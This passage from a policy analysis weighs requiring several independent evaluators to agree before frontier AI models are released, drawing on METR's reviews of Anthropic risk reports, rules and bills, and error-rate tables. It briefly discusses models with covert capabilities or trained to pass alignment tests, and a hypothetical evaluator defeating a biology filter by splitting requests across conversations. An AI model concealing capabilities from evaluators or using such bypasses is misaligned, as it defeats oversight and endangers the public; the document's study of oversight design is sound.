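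Meanwhile, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It also promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Both arrangements could be valuable, but tests of Mythos 5 cannot establish that Mythos 5.1 is safe. UK AISI had also recently published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by agents using Mythos 5. The reporting does not connect those findings to UK AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1, but a voluntary arrangement would let a developer drop an evaluator for publishing such findings.

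If the law had required UK AISI's clearance under a 3-of-3 rule, Anthropic would have had to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before releasing it. But the US government could then have blocked the release by denying UK AISI access to the model, even if CAISI had no objection. A 2-of-3 rule would have prevented this, because CAISI and a private evaluator could have cleared the model, but it would also have made UK AISI's opinion optional again. If a panel includes foreign evaluators, the law therefore needs to guarantee them access to the model, however many approvals it requires.

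If UK AISI may start testing only after the US government has finished, it will often know that the US found nothing alarming enough to stop the release, which could lead it to expect the same result. It would also have less time to test before launch.

### How METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low

Evaluators can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. METR published a review of this part of the report on 20 October, and its best guess was also that the risk was low, so a panel that counted verdicts would record two matching votes.

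Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. It also argues that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the milder problems it knows about or might have missed.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also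 thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Because of this difference, Anthropic and METR could disagree about the next model if it is much better at acting covertly, even if neither has changed its mind about alignment or safeguards. Anthropic could still argue that the model is well aligned and that its safeguards would contain any harm, but METR would have lost its main reason for thinking the risk low. Readers could anticipate this disagreement from a record of the two organizations' reasons on earlier models, but not from their votes alone.

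METR's agreement also adds less evidence than a separate investigation would. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was checking the text.

METR had much more access for a second review, which examined whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two might therefore disagree about a release if the decision depended on that threshold rather than on the level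 of catastrophic risk.

Other evaluators would struggle to check METR's reasoning on this question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have read it differently.

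A yes-or-no vote would also have been a poor way to record METR's view of the previous risk report. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. An evaluator can reject an argument for safety without believing that the model is dangerous. This counts as an objection if the developer has to prove that the model is safe, but not if the evaluator has to prove that it is dangerous.

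Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, three evaluators could all report a low risk because none of them has a method that would reveal a high one.

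### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

These cases cannot show how often evaluators disagree, because newspapers rarely cover releases on which evaluators agree. Fable 5 made the news because a government forced it offline. The cases also do not establish who was right, and nobody can know whether a panel would have changed what happened in June 2026.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, covers a larger sample of 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

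The researchers judged that 179 of the 211 adverse findings involved a significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company said publicly that the finding had prompted it. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

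Companies may have fixed some of the problems behind that 86 percent of serious findings without announcing the fix or crediting the evaluator. OpenAI's fix to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's warning, for example, would count under the Belfer Center's definition only if OpenAI itself had published the change and credited SecureBio. Some findings may also concern models that a company was about to replace.

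Still, outsiders cannot rely on repairs they cannot verify. If evaluators had to agree before release, the developer would have a reason to show them its fixes, because they could withhold clearance until it did. A simpler rule could achieve part of this with only one evaluator, by requiring the developer to answer each serious finding publicly and let the evaluator test the fix. The Belfer Center favours formal procedures of this kind, modelled on oversight in sectors such as drugs, energy and transport. Readers cannot tell from its figures how much a second evaluator would add.

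## What current rules require, and how an agreement requirement could be written

None of the main rules for frontier AI appears to make a release depend on several evaluators agreeing, and the leading bills in the US Congress would not change that. Most call for no more than one outside evaluator. Where someone has the power to stop a model, it is a government official or a court.

### Rules and pledges already in place

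Under the American executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), one official, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), decides after consulting other officials whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order authorizes no licensing or preclearance requirement, so a developer can go ahead after 30 days whatever the government has found. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, which leaves no outside experts to catch its mistakes.

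In September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The external auditor assesses whether the controls work, not whether a particular model is fit to release. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

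California's SB 53 is binding, but mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new model, report the extent to which it used outside evaluators, which it chooses itself. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the law gives the state no say in whether a model is released. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which covers a federal bill meant to override such laws, treats Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related statute. It describes the subject of these laws as transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and does not mention approval of releases.

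The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and find no suitable evaluator. The developer appoints the evaluators and sends its own report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. It can release the model without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can later ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer for refusing.

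### Bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. Each developer would choose and pay its own IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill would not require a report before a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so both launches could have fallen between two reports. However, an IVO that learned of a change serious enough to overturn its last finding would have to report again within seven days.

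If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, and this is the only point at which anyone could stop one. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would license the IVOs, but explicitly allows the Secretary to act without that official's agreement.

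The bill's closest provision to requiring a second opinion is a power to order extra assessments, including to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". A different IVO could do this work but doesn't have to, and the bill has no rule for what happens if the two assessments conflict.

The same sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also relies on a single IVO. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and have CAISI certify the auditors. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that neither text requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

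Neither is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

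### What companies and evaluators have proposed

OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules in June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that the proposal was far more specific about overriding state laws than about risk thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. The proposal therefore leaves open most of what an agreement requirement would have to settle.

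Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would require each developer to engage "at least one" qualified evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the company about it, and publish a review that states any disagreement with the company's key claims. Anthropic offers several options for blocking releases. In one, an agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if an evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, but could not act on its own view of the risk. This would make a politically motivated block harder, but it would also make the choice of evaluator more important, because a lenient one would leave the agency with little to act on.

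In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation under five headings: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei would give the government power to block risky training. None of the five headings is about requiring evaluators to agree.

Evaluators have not asked for that either. More than 100 people, including staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories call on every frontier company to embed several evaluation organizations across different risks, and to let them share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company staff's. In the terms used earlier, this is coverage and advice. They also want evaluators to have full editorial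 control, direct access to company boards and protection from retaliation. Members of a voting panel would need all of these too.

### The question and the number of votes

The FRONTIER Act treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be a poor standard for a panel to apply, because evaluators who accept all the same test results could still disagree about how much to value benefits such as faster medical research. Legislators or a regulator should probably make that trade-off in advance and give the panel a narrower question.

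For biology, evaluators might have to decide whether access to the model, with its launch safeguards, raises the share of novices who complete a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks by more than ten percentage points (an arbitrary figure here) compared with access to a search engine. The rule also has to state the burden of proof, so that evaluators know how to vote after an inconclusive test.

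Anthropic's framework lists four risks: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If each risk has its own panel, a safe model must pass all four, so it is more likely to be wrongly blocked than with a single panel. The table uses the earlier illustrative rate of 10 percent for how often each evaluator objects to a safe model, and assumes that evaluators' errors are independent.

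| Rule for the four risks | Safe models held by at least one panel | Evaluations per model |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator for each | 34% | 4 |
| 2-of-3 for each | 11% | 12 |
| 3-of-3 for biology, 2-of-3 for the others | 33% | 12 |
| 3-of-3 for each | 72% | 12 |

Requiring evaluators to agree unanimously on every risk would block nearly three-quarters of safe models at the first attempt, so unanimity is plausible only for one or two of the gravest risks. If one evaluator assessed each risk and could veto release, the rule would hold back about as many safe models as a mixed system that takes three times the work.

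The last column shows the larger obstacle. If 20 frontier models were released a year, another made-up figure, they would need 240 evaluations. CAISI's entire budget, which is $15 million according to Sexton, would provide $62,500 for each. That is roughly the price of the single unpublished software vulnerability that one tester told Axios he needed for realistic cyber tests. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. That would provide about $417,000 per evaluation if CAISI did nothing else. Developers would almost certainly have to pay for most of the testing.

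A third evaluator could test the model only when the first two disagree, like the third reader in breast screening. The model still needs two clearances, so the error rates match those of an ordinary 2-of-3 rule, but a safe model needs 2.18 evaluations per risk on average instead of three. However, the 18 percent of safe models on which the first two evaluators disagree have to wait for another round of tests. The regulator should name the third evaluator before the first two report. Otherwise the developer could buy the tie-breaking opinion it wanted, as bond issuers did with Fitch.

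### Choosing and paying the evaluators

The Gujarat experiment is the best argument for not letting developers choose or pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's framework includes similar remedies. Under it, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them.

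Random assignment does little if only three organizations can do the work, because every panel of three is then the same. With six organizations there are 20 possible panels, or ten if one organization is excluded for a conflict of interest. So the rule may have to start with the risks that have enough evaluators and use a single evaluator, or a tie-breaker, for the rest. Licences should be specific to a risk, or the draw could put a group that studies cyber attacks on a biology panel.

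The draw could fail to produce independent assessments if panel members share subcontractors. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hand parts of an assessment to a specialist while remaining responsible for the result. If three IVOs on one panel all hire the same virology laboratory, they cast three votes based on one set of tests. The regulator would have to check for overlap among subcontractors as well as among the panel's members.

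The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as another source of evaluators for cyber capabilities. These centres have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Under the proposal, the centres would assess models and federal agencies would still make the decisions. One of these centres could sit on a panel, but including two would be riskier because the Defense Department could influence both.

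Evaluators have incentives besides pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO that objects to a safe model faces no comparable penalty. When developers choose their auditors, an evaluator's fear of losing clients discourages it from objecting. Random assignment removes that pressure, as intended, but the licence rule still gives evaluators strong reasons to object when in doubt. Under a 3-of-3 rule, one nervous evaluator could then hold up most releases. A regulator that assigns evaluators at random should therefore keep a record of objections that later evidence did not support.

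### Sealed verdicts, dissents and deadlines

Each evaluator should run its own tests and file its findings with the regulator before seeing anyone else's. The FRONTIER Act already covers part of this, because IVOs would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. For a panel, the regulator would open all three reports together. The evaluators could then read one another's evidence and change their votes, and the regulator would publish the first and final votes. Without the first votes, nobody could later work out how often evaluators disagree or how often they change their votes to match the others.

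A published dissent lets customers, other governments and the next panel see what worried the minority. But in biology and cybersecurity, fully explaining an objection may show readers how to get past the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions for public safety, national security and trade secrets, with a description of what was removed and why. A published dissent could likewise give the vote and a general reason, with the method in a confidential annex. The other evaluators would also need access to the annex to check the reported fault.

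An evaluator may also miss the deadline. Suppose each of three evaluators has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so and otherwise errs at the usual rates.

| If an evaluator misses the deadline | Dangerous models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| Its silence counts as a clearance | 19.1% | 2.3% |
| Its silence counts as an objection | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| A reserve evaluator replaces it in time | 10.4% | 2.8% |

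If an evaluator's failure to give a verdict by the deadline counts as approval, a 2-of-3 panel is barely better at stopping dangerous models than one evaluator who always finishes. This rule also rewards a developer for answering questions slowly. If a missing verdict holds up the release instead, an evaluator can block it by doing nothing and never has to defend an objection. Calling in a reserve evaluator gives the best balance, but the reserve has to be ready to start at once, or the developer must wait extra days. Under any of these rules, the evaluation period should start only when the evaluators have the final version of the model and the access they need, and it should pause whenever the developer withholds either.

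### A model with one dissent

In a hypothetical case, a developer submits a model to a biology panel under a 2-of-3 rule. The evaluators use the question about novices, and each may clear the model only if it can rule out an increase above the ten-point threshold.

On day 0, the developer hands over a fixed version of the model, including its filters and settings. The regulator excludes one evaluator that did paid work for the developer last year, then randomly draws evaluators A, B and C, plus a reserve.

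On day 20, the three evaluators file sealed reports. A ran a small study with novices and found an increase of three points. B had experts attack the safeguards, and they got nothing useful. Both clear the model. C objects because its staff got past the biological filter in 6 of 50 attempts by splitting a request across several conversations.

Two clearances are enough, so the model would be released on day 20 under a simple count. A better rule would delay the count whenever an evaluator objects because of a specific fault that others can test. C would then send its method to A and B, who would have five days to try it.

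**On day 25,** both reproduce the fault. A decides that the answers it obtained would not have helped the people in its study, so it still clears the model. B agrees. C still objects because it believes a more patient novice could assemble the answers into something useful.

**On day 27**, the regulator announces a clearance by two votes to one and attaches C's dissent. The process has taken less than the 30 days that the June executive order allows for government access.

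If 5 percent of submitted models are dangerous and the evaluators err independently at the usual rates, a model with two clearances and one objection has a 2.0 percent chance of being dangerous. The chance is 0.06 percent for a model with three clearances, though misses with a common cause could erase that difference, as the calculation of error rates showed. The rule could therefore attach conditions to a split clearance, such as requiring the developer to limit the model to vetted customers until it repairs the filter and C confirms the repair. A 3-of-3 rule would have delayed the release until the repair was done, which might have taken a week or several months.

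If the fault had changed B's mind, the model would have failed by two votes to one. The five-day check matters more in that case than the choice between 2-of-3 and 3-of-3, because without it B would never have learned what C had found.

### Overrides, appeals and later changes

Governments will want to be able to act without the panel, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are a useful starting point. The Secretary's provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If that had been law in June, Commerce would have needed a different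 ground for using export controls on Fable 5.

An agreement requirement could be added to this scheme without much rewriting. The Secretary could still suspend a model for 45 days without anyone's agreement, but a final order would need two of the three evaluators on the model's panel to agree that the new evidence showed a danger. An assessment as long as SecureBio's of GPT-6.2 Astra would fit within the 45 days and leave time to compare results. The Secretary could still act quickly, but could no longer keep a model off the market for months against the evidence. Some will think this too weak, because a Secretary who was right about the danger but couldn't persuade the evaluators would have to let the model return.

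An override can also release a model that the panel has held, for example because the armed forces need it to defend against an attack. This kind of override should have tighter limits than a suspension, because nobody can take back weights or information once they have spread. It could apply only to named users, expire after a fixed period, and leave the panel's verdict in place for everyone else.

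Developers also need a way to appeal. A court can decide whether the evaluators had a conflict of interest, answered the written question and received the access the rule required. A second panel, drawn at random, could judge better than a court whether a study of novices was good science. But every extra panel gives a dangerous model another chance to be approved, so the developer should have to show a specific error in the first evaluation before it gets a second panel.

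Developers may change a model after it has been cleared. The FRONTIER Act would require a new risk report for any "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model or adding a major feature, and would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria. A panel rule could have three levels. A change to the interface would need only a notice. If one safeguard changed, the members of the panel for that risk would retest it. New training or a release of the weights would require all four panels to start again. Developers will argue about which level applies, so the regulator should decide, and a developer that guesses wrong should lose its clearance. If clearances also had expiry dates, the panels would eventually review any changes that the definitions miss.

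### Secrets, classified evidence and internal use

Each additional evaluator increases the risk of a leak, and evaluators often need versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If each evaluator has a 1 percent chance per year of having such a version stolen, the chance of a theft from at least one of three is about 3 percent. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to have security that matches the sensitivity of their access, which is reasonable but makes it more expensive to become an evaluator. Evaluators could instead work on the developer's premises and machines. This would protect the weights better, but it would let the developer watch the tests, and all three evaluators would rely on the developer's systems working as described.

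Classified evidence is a harder problem for a panel than for a single regulator. The NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, and Sexton notes that a government body such as CAISI can use secret intelligence more easily than private auditors can. If CAISI sits on a panel with two private evaluators, it may object for reasons that the others cannot examine or answer. Cyber panels could admit only evaluators with security clearances, but this would shrink a small pool and probably rule out foreign institutes. Alternatively, panels could exclude classified evidence from the vote and leave the government to act on it under its emergency power, within that power's time limits.

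That would also help with political vetoes. Sexton warns that giving the executive branch the release decision invites White House interference, and Leicht, in *send them in*, worries that too large a role for national security agencies would move power far from democratic oversight. If officials wanted to block a model but could not persuade a second evaluator on a 2-of-3 panel, they would have to use a public order with an expiry date.

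A release gate cannot prevent harm that a model does inside the company before release. The FRONTIER Act's assessments cover internal use, and large developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from it, normally every three months. Requiring the panel's clearance before internal use would be far more disruptive, because a developer's engineers may want to use a new version on the day that training ends, and a 27-day wait before each one would slow all the research that depends on it. Some people see this as an advantage. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A compromise would be to require the panel's clearance before internal use only when the developer's own tests show that a model has crossed a defined threshold, for instance in its ability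 to automate research.

### Rival remedies

Much of the money and talent that three evaluators need could go to one good regulator instead. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A well-funded CAISI could hire the best people, see classified evidence and build up experience across every developer's models. The earlier figures allow a rough comparison. If half of evaluators' misses have a common cause, a 2-of-3 panel falsely clears 13.1 percent of dangerous models and holds back 2.8 percent of safe ones. A single regulator would do as well if extra money cut its miss rate from 20 to 13.1 percent and its rate of wrong objections from 10 to 2.8 percent, but nobody knows whether it would. A larger budget also wouldn't protect the regulator from capture or a change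 of administration, and Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. The regulator could also follow the European Medicines Agency's example by having two internal teams write separate reports.

Embedded evaluators address the timing problem better than any panel that meets at the point of release. They can watch a model during training, read internal messages about a fault, and see how staff use a model that the public may not get for months. Amodei writes that Anthropic has unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators and has begun working with some. But they depend on the company for nearly everything they see, and they can report a danger but not stop it. After months of working beside a developer's staff, they may also start to share the staff's assumptions. A rule could combine embedding and voting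 by giving one seat on the panel to an evaluator who has worked inside the company and two to evaluators who have not.

Liability can work without evaluators. A developer that had to pay for the harm its model caused would have a reason to use everything it knows about the model, including things no outsider would think to test. This works well for moderate harms but badly for catastrophes, because a company with $50 billion in assets that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. Legislators would also have to decide how a clearance affects liability. Anthropic argues that compliance with a federal regime should not give a developer immunity. The FRONTIER Act would protect the IVO by letting people sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to get any organization to take on the work, but it removes one reason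 to be careful.

An advisory second opinion is the cheapest option and the easiest to add to existing rules. A second evaluator would test the model and publish its view but could not block release, and the developer would have to respond publicly to any serious findings before releasing the model. The FDA usually follows its advisers even though it doesn't have to, but it is a public agency with no product to sell. AI developers do have products to sell, so the law would have to require them to respond. Even then, a company could publish a weak response and go ahead. If this happened often, legislators could cite the ignored warnings as grounds for giving the second evaluator a binding vote. They would also have their first real data on how often two evaluators of the same model disagree.
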